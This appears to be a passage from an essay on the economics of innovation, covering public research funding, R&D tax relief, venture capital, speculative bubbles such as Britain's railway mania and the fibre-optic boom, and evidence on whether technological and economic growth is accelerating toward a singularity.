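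Howell and colleagues also studied two kinds of competition that the US Air Force ran side by side. In specified competitions, officials named the technology they wanted, such as a replacement for a particular silver paint on aircraft. In open competitions, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition led to more patents, more venture capital and more military use of the technology. Winning a specified one had no measurable effect on any of these. Howell concludes that a programme's design appears to matter more than the amount it spends, which counts against any theory that treats all research money as equally productive.

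### Cheaper research through tax relief

A tax credit lets the company choose which research to do. In 2008 the British government doubled the size limit for its more generous research tax relief, from €43 million in assets to €86 million. A company under the limit could now deduct £175 from its taxable profits for every £100 it spent on research, while a larger one could deduct £130. Companies under the limit that made no profit could claim cash instead.

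Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it, based on their 2007 assets, before they had much reason to adjust their size. In the 2020 draft, companies below the limit more than doubled their R&D and filed about 60 percent more patents. A summary by the American Economic Association, which published the final article, gives the difference as only about 5 percent. The 60 percent figure fits better with the abstract of the final version, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023), which rules out an elasticity below 2 for patenting with respect to the cost of research. The relief cut that cost by about a fifth, so an elasticity of 2 would mean roughly 40 percent more patents.

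Companies can relabel ordinary spending as research to get a tax break. A study of Chinese firms by Chen and colleagues found that relabelling explained about 30 percent of the apparent increase in R&D. It is harder to inflate patent counts this way. In Britain, companies working on technologies similar to those of the firms that received the tax break also began to patent more, which is direct evidence of spillovers.

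The companies that responded most were short of cash. Research is hard to finance with a loan, because most of the money goes on salaries, which a bank cannot repossess, and outsiders struggle to judge the project. Venture capital exists partly to fill this gap. The grants Howell studied also worked best for young, small firms. These studies therefore measure the effect of funding where money is scarce, and provide little evidence about the effect of another billion dollars on a company that can already raise as much as it wants.

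### From a few companies to a whole economy

Comparing winners and losers of research funding can give a misleading estimate of its effect on the whole economy. The gap between them overstates the total gain if a winner hires an engineer away from a loser, and understates it if a loser learns from a winner's research.

Even if the total were correct, it would not mean that invention was accelerating. If the lower NIH elasticity, 0.44, applied to all research, and spending kept growing at the OECD's 2.6 percent a year, the number of patents would grow by about 1.1 percent a year. That growth rate would not rise, and it would fall if research productivity declined.

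Patents can also rise while open knowledge falls, so patent counts alone can be a misleading measure of how funding cuts affect invention. Howell and colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities whose fields lost federal funding. The researchers became twice as likely to appear as an inventor on a patent, but they published less, especially basic and highly cited work, and their chance of founding a high-tech company nearly halved. These changes occurred partly because private funders replaced the government and claimed rights to the results.

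Wars and national programmes are large enough to show effects beyond individual companies. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,000 contracts for work on radar, medicines and other military needs. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared places and technologies by how much of their wartime invention the office had funded. Heavily funded places became centres of the funded technologies and were still patenting more in the 1970s. High-tech employment and new companies also grew there.

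This looks like momentum, though war started it rather than profit. The office chose contractors who could deliver quickly, so it favoured places that were already strong, and some of them might have pulled ahead anyway. Gross and Sampat base their case on timing, since the gap opened after the wartime funding arrived, in the fields that received it.

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied the whole US economy in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They searched the history of federal research budgets since the Second World War for large changes unrelated to the state of the economy. Business productivity rose many years after an increase in civilian research funding. They estimated returns of 150 to 300 percent and attributed about a quarter of postwar growth in business productivity to government research. They found no comparable gain from defence research.

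Those returns are several times higher than the usual estimates for private research. They are uncertain because one country's postwar history contains few large budget changes, and the delayed effects of those changes overlap. Even if the true return were only a third as high, the government would still be a major source of the technology that companies sell.

The space race had a more modest effect. In *Moonshot* (2025), Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley used the fact that Soviet progress influenced which technologies the American space agency, NASA, needed. Counties whose inventors already specialised in those technologies were well placed to win contracts, and manufacturing output, employment and investment grew in their space-related industries. But the gains were about as large as economists would expect from other kinds of government spending, so the research itself had no obvious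 extra benefit.

The two findings are hard to reconcile, because the space programme caused one of the largest swings in civilian research funding. The main benefits of space research may have reached industries and places that Kantor and Whalley did not study, or medical and basic research may have produced most of the gains that Fieldhouse and Mertens measured. In either case, the space programme achieved its technical goal without setting off runaway growth, even locally.

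### Did the state invent the market's products?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato made the best-known case for the state in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). Her main example is the iPhone, which uses the internet, satellite navigation, touchscreens and the voice assistant Siri. Public money, much of it military, supported early work on all four. She argues that the state did more than correct a market failure, because it took the early risks and private investors arrived once the technology looked safe. Azoulay and colleagues give a medical example, the leukaemia drug Gleevec, which the Swiss company Novartis developed from decades of government-funded research on genetic mutations and cell signalling.

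Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi replied in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that governments fund so much research that public money turns up in the history of almost any product. They argue that this does not prove that the product depended on it, or that the same money would have achieved less in private hands. They also point out that officials who paid for military communications were not trying to create a smartphone. Companies had to work out what customers wanted and combine hundreds of components to make it.

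At least in medicine and among small energy firms, the cut-off studies support Mazzucato's claim that public funding can produce inventions that companies would not have made without it. They also give some support to her critics, who doubt the state's foresight. Half of the patents from NIH grants concerned a disease other than the one the grant was meant to address, and the Air Force did better when it stopped specifying what it wanted. The state seems to be useful mainly because it will pay for research without knowing where it will lead. None of these studies can show what would have happened with no public research, since they measure only the effect of slightly more or less of it.

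### How AI research moved into companies

Governments also funded much of the early research in artificial intelligence. The US Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, supported the main AI laboratories at American universities. The field shrank in the 1970s, when the American and British governments grew impatient with its progress and cut their funding. Companies did not replace the money, because the research had produced little they could sell.

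Neural networks were out of fashion for much of the following decades, but Geoffrey Hinton kept working on them in Toronto with support from Canadian public research funds. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that much of the field changed direction. Training their network depended on two graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games, and gamers' spending had paid for the development of that hardware.

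Google bought the three researchers' company the following year, and other companies began hiring from universities. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 70 percent of new American AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004. Companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. US civilian agencies spent about $1.5 billion on AI research in 2021, which a single large company could match.

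Profit therefore explains the speed of AI development since 2012 better than it explains the field's origins. For half a century, governments paid for most of the research that made the commercial boom possible, for reasons that had little to do with commercial products. Once companies saw a potential product, they supplied more money than any research agency had ever offered.

The shift also affects spillovers. In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. Such secrecy lets a company keep more of the return on its research, which gives it more reason to invest, but it leaves university researchers and rival companies with less to build on.

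## What do venture capital, stock markets and bubbles add?

A young company with no sales cannot pay for research out of profits, and banks rarely lend it the money, partly because it has little collateral and partly because a lender earns only interest if the company succeeds. Suppose ten start-ups need $1 million each, nine will fail completely and the tenth will be worth $20 million. A bank that lends to all ten at 10 percent interest gets back $1.1 million of its $10 million, and would have to charge 900 percent to break even. An investor who pays the same $10 million for 60 percent of each company gets $12 million.

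Shares also let investors spread the risk of one project across many holdings, as Bernstein (2011) points out in an early draft of *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*. Consistent with this argument, Brown, Martinsson and Petersen found that better-developed credit markets modestly increased investment in fixed capital but had no effect on R&D, which depended on access to share finance.

### Paying in stages

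Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for part ownership, hoping that a few will succeed greatly. Venture funds raise much of it from pension funds and university endowments, and they usually pay it out in stages.

Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 10 percent chance of being worth $80 million. An investor who pays everything at the start loses $2 million on average. Now suppose the first $1 million pays for an experiment that shows whether the idea works. The investor spends the other $9 million only if the experiment succeeds, which happens one time in ten. The average cost falls to $1.9 million while the average return stays at $8 million, so the project is now worth funding even though the technology is no better.

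Most such bets still fail. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) cites estimates that about half of venture-backed companies end up worth nothing to their investors, and that 10 percent of investments produce 85 percent of the returns. Sequoia Capital, a leading fund, put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and sold its stake for $4 billion in 2005. Bessemer Ventures, another leading fund, had passed up chances to invest in Google, Intel and Apple.

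Staging can fail if nobody is willing to make the next payment. A start-up whose experiment succeeds during a financial slump may still run out of money. In a theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call this financing risk. Investors can protect a company by giving it more money at the start, but then they lose much of the benefit of being able to stop funding it. So when they expect money to be scarce, they choose safer companies, and the most inventive ones suffer most.

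### Does venture capital cause invention?

Venture investors look for promising companies, so those companies might have done well without them. A change in American pension rules provides a test. Until 1979, pension managers feared that investing in start-ups would break their legal duty to be prudent. The US Department of Labor then made clear that such investments were allowed, and venture funds suddenly had much more money for reasons unrelated to the state of technology.

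Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, used this change in a study of 20 American industries over three decades. Patenting rose significantly when an industry received more venture capital. Venture capital averaged less than 3 percent of R&D spending between 1983 and 1992, but they estimate that it may have accounted for 8 percent of industrial innovations. A dollar of venture capital thus appeared about three times as effective at producing patents as a dollar of ordinary corporate research, according to a comparison quoted by SSTI, a US organisation that promotes regional innovation.

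That ratio doesn't mean ten times as much venture capital would produce ten times as many of these innovations. Start-ups build on university and corporate research that their investors did not pay for, and the best opportunities probably attract money first. By the same estimate, other sources of finance accounted for 92 percent of industrial innovations.

Li (2025) used records of more than 450,000 American scientists to study how the same pension reform affected who starts companies. After the reform, scientists with expertise in intangible work, which gives a bank little to repossess, founded 6 percent more businesses relative to those in tangible fields. The effect was concentrated in counties where venture investors were present, as the theory of lending would predict.

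Venture investors also advise companies, sit on their boards and replace their managers. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) uses new airline routes to separate the effect of this involvement from investors' skill at choosing companies. In 1,131 cases between 1977 and 2006, a new route shortened the journey between a lead investor and a company it had already invested in, by an average of about two hours round trip. The company then produced 3.1 percent more patents, and citations per patent rose by 5.8 percent. The estimates account for local booms at either end of the route, which might have both attracted airlines and helped inventors. The effects are small, but so was the reduction in travel time. They show that supervision helps, but not how much a company would lose without any venture capital.

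Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda, who had each produced some of the evidence in the model's favour, argued in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020) that it suits only a very narrow band of technologies. A software company can often learn within a year or two, and for a few million dollars, whether customers want its product. A new kind of reactor may take a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars to test. If the first experiment in the example above cost $9 million instead of $1 million, the average cost would be $9.1 million and the project would lose money again.

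Benjamin Gaddy, Varun Sivaram and Francis O'Sullivan calculated in 2016 that venture funds had put about $25 billion into clean energy between 2006 and 2011 and lost more than half of it. Lerner and Nanda worried that a few funds control much of the venture capital, so a few investors' tastes influence which radical technologies get funded.

### After a company goes public

Companies that have outgrown venture funds can raise larger sums on the stock market. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied American high-technology firms during the research boom of the 1990s. Young firms spent more on R&D when their cash flow rose or they sold more shares. Mature firms did not, presumably because they could already pay for the research they wanted. The effects on young firms were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the boom.

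This is some of the best evidence that finance can change a whole country's research spending, not just that of a few companies. But it measures only spending, and inventions don't always rise in proportion.

Going public may also change what a company invents. Companies often go public just after a breakthrough, so their later inventions might be less impressive anyway. To account for this, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that went public with others that filed to do so and then withdrew. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index, which is heavy in technology shares, falls in the two months after they file. A brief fall should have little other effect on a company's research over the next five years, and Bernstein found that similar falls at other times did not predict any change in that research.

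Going public cut citations per patent by about 40 percent but left the number of patents unchanged. The companies' inventions became more conventional. Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that inventors became about 18 percent more likely to leave, and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48 percent. The drop was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, so pressure from shareholders may explain part of it. Wies and Moorman (2015), in *Going Public*, describe a similar trade-off in which listed companies innovate more but make fewer breakthroughs.

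The newly listed companies replaced some of their own invention by acquiring other companies. Almost a third of their patents over the next five years came from these acquisitions, and they were better than the ones from their own laboratories. Some of the inventors who left also started new companies. Bernstein's result therefore doesn't show that stock markets reduce invention overall. Venture investors fund early work because the company might later be floated or sold to a listed company, and none of these comparisons includes that incentive.

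### What investors fund in a boom

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked for a way to tell whether investors in a boom carelessly fund worse companies, as many people assume, or fund riskier ones. Both kinds fail often, but risky companies should succeed on a larger scale when they do succeed.

One study followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004. Start-ups first funded in a quiet quarter, at the 25th percentile of funding activity, had about a 20 percent chance of going bankrupt. For those first funded in a busy quarter, at the 75th percentile, the chance was 35 percent. But among companies that went public, those first funded in busy quarters were worth $54 million more on the day they listed. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

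Booms often begin because a new technology has appeared, which might attract both money and risk-takers. To separate the effect of money from the effect of technology, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount investors had put into buyout funds, which purchase established businesses, five to eight quarters earlier. Pension funds and endowments tend to treat buyout and venture funds as one category, so when they put more into buyout funds they also put more into venture funds, regardless of what start-ups are doing. The pattern was stronger in this test. The same venture investors made riskier choices in busy periods than in quiet ones, and the most experienced among them had the largest successes.

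Abundant money therefore seems to fund more experimentation, which supports the idea of economic momentum. But the patent comparison covers only companies that went public, so it cannot show whether a dollar invested in a boom produces more invention than one invested in a quiet year once the boom's additional failures are included.

### Perez's cycle

Carlota Perez, a British-Venezuelan economic historian, made financial manias part of a general theory in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, based in turn on water-powered machinery, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and the car, and computing. Each lasts about half a century or more and follows the same sequence.

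1. Irruption: a new technology appears, and its first users make good profits in an economy that is otherwise slowing down.
2. Frenzy: speculators rush in, share prices rise far beyond any likely earnings, and companies build more infrastructure than customers yet need.
3. Crash and turning point: prices collapse, and governments rewrite the rules for finance and for the new industries.
4. Deployment: established businesses adopt the technology, which spreads through the rest of the economy and brings broad growth.
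5. Maturity: markets fill up, returns fall, and investors start looking for something new.

In Carlota Perez's theory, the main type of funding changes halfway through a technological revolution. At first it is financial capital, which investors move quickly to wherever they expect a return. This makes it good for backing untried technologies but also prone to bubbles. After the crash, production capital takes over, which Wladawsky-Berger (2022), in a summary of her work, explains as the profits that businesses reinvest in what they already do. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, stresses that the speculative frenzy is useful in this theory because it pays for the new infrastructure.

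Britain's railways fit the sequence well. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 and soon paid dividends of almost 10 percent a year, when government bonds paid little more than 3 percent. Railway share prices roughly doubled between early 1843 and August 1845. Investors could buy shares with only a deposit and owed the rest as construction went on. Parliament authorised about 9,000 miles of new line between 1844 and 1847.

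By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value, but building continued long after prices began to fall because shareholders still owed the remaining payments on their shares. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at around 7 percent of national income. Promoters abandoned about a third of the authorised lines, yet the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850. In the following decades it carried coal, mail, fresh food and commuters on a scale that canals and coaches could not match.

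Investors paid for many duplicate lines, as rival companies connected the same towns. By the First World War Britain had about 20,000 miles of railway. The economic historian Mark Casson estimated in *The World's First Railway System* (2009) that a well-planned network of about 13,000 miles could have provided the same service. Not all of the excess dates from the 1840s.

The equivalent in the 1990s was fibre-optic cable. A 1996 law opened American telecommunications to more competition, and companies such as WorldCom, Global Crossing and Level 3 raised huge sums to lay cable across the country and under the oceans. People in the industry often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. This had been true briefly in the mid-1990s, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found in 1998 that traffic was doubling about once a year. Over five years, annual doubling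 multiplies traffic by 32, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 300,000.

Meanwhile, engineers were learning to send many colours of light down one fibre, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned. By contemporary estimates, less than a tenth of the new fibre was in use after the crash. Global Crossing, which had reported assets of $22 billion, went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought most of it for $250 million. Owners who had paid so little could sell capacity cheaply, and internet companies, including Google, bought unused fibre. Cheap long-distance capacity helped YouTube, which started in 2005, but viewers also needed fast home connections, which cable and telephone companies had to build separately.

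Perez's theory is harder to test than these cases suggest, because it rests on five revolutions whose dates she chose in hindsight. The dot-com crash was not followed by the broad prosperity she associates with deployment. In *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, Perez (2009) argued that the dot-com mania and the credit boom that ended in 2008 were two parts of one event, equivalent to the crash of 1929. She may be right, but her theory is difficult to refute if it can count two crashes as one.

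It also offers less support for a singularity than its account of frenzy might suggest, because every revolution in the sequence ends in saturation and falling returns, and the cycle does not get much shorter from one to the next. Nor is deployment automatic. In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, Perez (2012) gives governments a large part in bringing it about. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024), she regards AI as part of the computing revolution that began in the 1970s, not as a new revolution.

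### Must investors be irrational?

Perez attributes the frenzy to speculation. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, showed that prices might rise and fall in the same way even if every investor were rational. In their model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be, so businesses try it on a small scale. Failure would affect only a small part of an investor's wealth, so investors can diversify the risk away. Good results make the whole economy more likely to adopt the technology. Investors then can't diversify the risk away, so they demand a higher return for bearing it.

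The higher return investors want can outweigh the larger payment they expect from better technology. A share expected to pay $100 in ten years is worth $56 today if investors want 6 percent a year. If better technology raises the expected payment to $120 but investors now want 10 percent, the price falls to $46.

Pástor and Veronesi add that the pattern looks more foolish in hindsight than it was, because historians study the technologies that succeeded and investors at the time could not know which would. Their model fits some features of American railway shares before 1857 and internet shares before 2002. In both cases, the new industry's shares fell further than others and became more sensitive to the overall market.

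Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran Pástor and Veronesi's model with its original code and found that the price bubble appears only when businesses must decide whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date. Near that date, a little good news can change the likely decision from never adopting to adopting now, so risk jumps and prices drop. When businesses can adopt at any time, risk builds up gradually and share prices rise throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had reported that the two versions behaved alike, but for the version with flexible timing they showed the ratio of share prices to the companies' book value, which can fall while prices rise.

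The dot-com crash also did not fit the model's most distinctive prediction, that prices fall while profits are still improving. Gutierrez and Ready found that the profitability of internet-era Nasdaq companies fell sharply along with their share prices.

Pástor and Veronesi proposed a simpler rational explanation in 2006, and it fits this evidence better. Uncertainty about growth can itself make a share more valuable. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and investors want a 10 percent return. If everyone knows that the payment will then grow by 5 percent a year, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 2 percent or 8 percent, the share is worth either $12.50 or $50, so a reasonable price today is $31.25. If investors then learn that growth will be 2 percent, the price falls by 60 percent, although nobody made a mistake. Some dot-com investors were surely foolish, but a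 crash alone does not prove that the money was badly invested.

### Faster technology or earlier spending?

A bubble might speed technology up permanently or only bring spending forward. If it only brings spending forward, investment should run above its trend during the boom and below it after the crash. American venture investment roughly followed this pattern, falling from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. Companies whose experiments had gone well then struggled to raise their next round, a problem Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call financing risk.

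Building infrastructure before it is needed is expensive. If capital costs 8 percent a year, building something five years early raises its real cost by 47 percent. Trenches and cables can remain usable until customers arrive, but the electronics at either end of the cables become obsolete within years, as do the chips in AI data centres.

The case for a lasting effect is stronger for knowledge, because others can keep using research after the company that paid for it has gone bankrupt. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue in *Boom* (2024) that bubbles also solve a coordination problem. An online shop is worth little without customers who have internet connections, and few people will pay for a connection before there are shops. Shared excitement leads different investors to build all the pieces at once. But booms also draw engineers away from less fashionable work, and no study has measured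 the net effect.

Railways allow a rough comparison between a mania and a plan. The French government laid out the country's main lines under an 1842 law and let private companies operate them, but building went slowly. In 1850, after its railway mania, Britain had about 3.4 times as many miles of railway as France, but by 1870 it had only 1.4 times as many. The mania does not explain all of the early gap, because Britain was richer and more industrial, and the revolution of 1848 disrupted French construction. But if the mania mainly gave Britain its railways sooner, we would expect the gap to narrow later, as it did.

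## Has technological change been speeding up?

A burst of investment may bring one technology forward, as it did with Britain's railways, without making the next arrive sooner. A singularity requires the overall pace of technological change to keep rising. Nobody can measure that pace directly, so economists rely on substitutes. They use population for the distant past, because until about 1800 better farming mostly led to more people rather than higher incomes. They use income per person and total factor productivity for modern times. For a single technology, they can count something physical, such as the transistors on a chip.

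### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combines two older ideas to explain a million years of population growth. Thomas Malthus had argued that technology limits population. When harvests improve, more children survive, until there are so many people to feed that everyone is as poor as before. Later economists argued that population also drives technology, because each person has a small chance of inventing something that everyone else can use. Together these ideas form a feedback loop in which a larger population produces more inventions, and those inventions allow the population to grow further.

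If the growth rate of technology rises in proportion to the number of possible inventors, the growth rate of population does too. Population p then grows hyperbolically, following dp/dt = cp², where c is a constant. Kremer tested this against estimates of world population and found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth per year. The table compares that rule with some of his data.

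| Year | World population (millions) | Actual growth over the next period (% a year) | Growth by Kremer's rule (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

Apart from disasters such as the Black Death, the rule works fairly well until the 1960s. Kremer found a similar pattern in three rival sets of population estimates.

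He also compared societies that had no contact with each other. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If people are the source of ideas, the largest territories should have advanced fastest. By 1500 the ranking by technology matched the ranking by size, from the Old World down to Flinders Island, where the inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. Five cases cannot rule out other explanations, such as Eurasia's larger supply of domesticable plants and animals.

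Kremer's loop does not require profit, investors or research budgets. If he is right, technology accelerated for thousands of years mainly because there were more people, and economic momentum was at most a secondary cause.

### One curve or several?

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, modelled the value of everything the world produces. His data run from about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $74 trillion in 2019. The model includes random shocks, so a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. He estimated that the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. That is enough to make output in the model infinite at a finite date.

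In David Roodman's model of economic growth, the median date for infinite output is 2047, plus or minus 16 years. Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports the same year. His colleague Tom Davidson noted in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives even odds of 30 percent annual growth by 2043. Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then crashed.

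The model fits worst in the period with the best data. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicts from earlier history, and since 1990 it has grown more slowly than the model predicts.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) argues that growth has sped up in steps. He divides the past two million years into three periods of roughly exponential growth. The hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years and the farming economy about every 909 years. The industrial economy has been doubling about every 15 years, although his preferred model implies that it is still speeding up towards a doubling time of about six years. His curves had an average error of under 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat unfairly favours Hanson's model, because a model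 with more adjustable parameters can fit almost any history better.

Hanson thinks only a few innovations have changed the growth rate of the whole economy. He counts farming and whatever started the Industrial Revolution among them, but not writing or computers. If another such change resembled the last two, he writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the world economy could soon take between a week and a month to double. He thinks the most likely cause is machines that can replace human labour. But two transitions are a small sample, and they have already been a poor guide to timing. When Hanson assumed that the industrial era would last for as many doublings as the hunting or farming era, his preferred model put the next transition in 1976 or 1996.

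Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubted that the data could support any of these curves. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he argued that Kremer's regressions show only that population growth is faster now than it used to be, which was already known. He thinks growth in earlier eras was probably irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. He also collected radiocarbon evidence suggesting that farming brought separate jumps in different regions.

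The datasets cannot confirm one another because they share sources. Kremer took most of his early figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on the same atlas for the years before 1500. Hanson used output figures from Bradford DeLong, who inferred incomes from Kremer's population figures.

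Kremer's partial defence is that random errors in the population estimates should hide his pattern rather than create it. An estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth after it look too fast, so small populations would appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what he found. This defence doesn't cover errors introduced by historians who fill gaps with a smooth curve, though he notes that McEvedy and Jones seem to have imagined long plateaus between inventions.

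In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes. He added that a series of ever faster episodes would also lead to something like a singularity, which is true if the series continues. We would have some reason to expect another acceleration if a single law explained the earlier ones, but much less if they were two separate accidents.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

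In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion. Kremer's rule gives almost the same date, since it reaches infinity 63 years after starting from the 1960 population of 3 billion. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman.

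The loop broke because it depended on people having more children as their incomes rose. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that a population could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. As technology improved faster than population could grow, incomes rose well above subsistence. Richer parents then chose to have fewer children, partly because more children survived and each cost more to educate. As a result, better technology still raised incomes but no longer increased the number of inventors.

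Kremer's fuller model includes this change, so the slowdown does not refute him, but it does mean that the mechanism behind the old acceleration has stopped working. According to *Hyperbolic growth* by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the doubling time of world output shrank from 1,000 years in the first millennium to 40 years around 1900 and 15 years by 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer.

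A richer society can still produce more ideas by moving workers into research or by building machines that do research. Rich countries have been moving workers into research for more than a century, but the share of people doing research cannot rise forever.

### Steady growth in rich countries

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. In the United States, it has grown by about 2 percent a year on average. Over the same period, organised research expanded from a few workshops and laboratories to an activity that accounts for nearly 3 percent of GDP in wealthy countries. If spending on research were enough to make technology accelerate, income growth should have sped up too.

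The economist Robert Gordon argues that technological progress has slowed. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he estimated how fast US total factor productivity grew in different periods.

| Period | Growth in US total factor productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40 |

Gordon credits the fast half-century to late-nineteenth-century inventions, including electric power, the internal combustion engine and running water. These transformed daily life in ways that could happen only once. A family that no longer has to carry water from a well cannot save that labour again. Computers and the internet brought a revival after 1994, but he thinks they changed a narrower part of life and had most of their effect on offices and shops within a decade.

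His account of the past has been more accurate than his forecast. He expected output per hour to grow by only 1.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2040, but so far it has grown faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, estimates that US productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, up from an average of 1.4 percent a year over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson thinks companies spent years reorganising themselves around AI and are beginning to see the results, but he cautions that it will take several more periods of growth to confirm this.

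Other estimates of productivity growth are less impressive. An Economist analysis, published in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, put growth in 2025 at about 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares recent growth to the recovery after 2009, when companies cut labour faster than output, whereas in the late 1990s output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate near the bottom of its range over the past two years.

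Even Brynjolfsson's estimate would not be a record. American output per hour grew by an average of 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, according to Gordon's figures.

### Kurzweil's forecast for 2026

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil complained that forecasters were assuming the US economy would grow by 3.5 percent a year for the next fifty years. He expected the underlying growth rate to double about every decade. Starting from 3.5 percent, the rate would reach 7 percent in 2011, 14 percent in 2021 and about 20 percent in 2026 (3.5 × 2^2.5 = 19.8), fast enough to double the economy in less than four years.

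The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in November. That growth was strong, but it was less than one-fourth of the forecast rate.

The forecast could seem plausible at the time. In *Kurzweilomics*, Kling (2005) applied the same rule to labour productivity, which had been growing by about 3.8 percent a year since 2001. He calculated growth of 7 percent a year in the decade to 2015 and 14 percent a year in the decade to 2025, which would have made workers seven times as productive and raised average income from $35,000 to more than $250,000. At the long-run average of about 2 percent a year, productivity rises by only about half in twenty years. Kurzweil and Kling both extrapolated from the short revival that Gordon's table shows between 1994 and 2004.

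Kurzweil's answer was that official statistics miss improvements in quality. He argued that if a $1,000 computer replaces a much worse one at the same price, statisticians may record no gain. He cited the economists Mark Bils and Peter Klenow, who estimated that the quality of existing goods was improving by 1.5 percent a year, while official figures allowed for only 0.5 percent.

The statistics do miss some growth, but far too little to make the forecast correct. Adding the missing percentage point to a growth rate of 4.3 percent gives 5.3 percent. Growth would reach 20 percent only if the statistics were missing more than 15 points every year.

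Measurement errors also affect older figures. In a 1996 study of the cost of artificial light from oil lamps to modern bulbs, the Yale economist William Nordhaus found that ordinary price indexes had overstated the rise in light's price since the start of the industrial age by a factor of about 900 to 1,600. If statisticians missed as much progress in 1900 as they do now, correcting the figures would raise growth in both periods and leave the trend flat, so Kurzweil's argument requires the errors to have become much larger.

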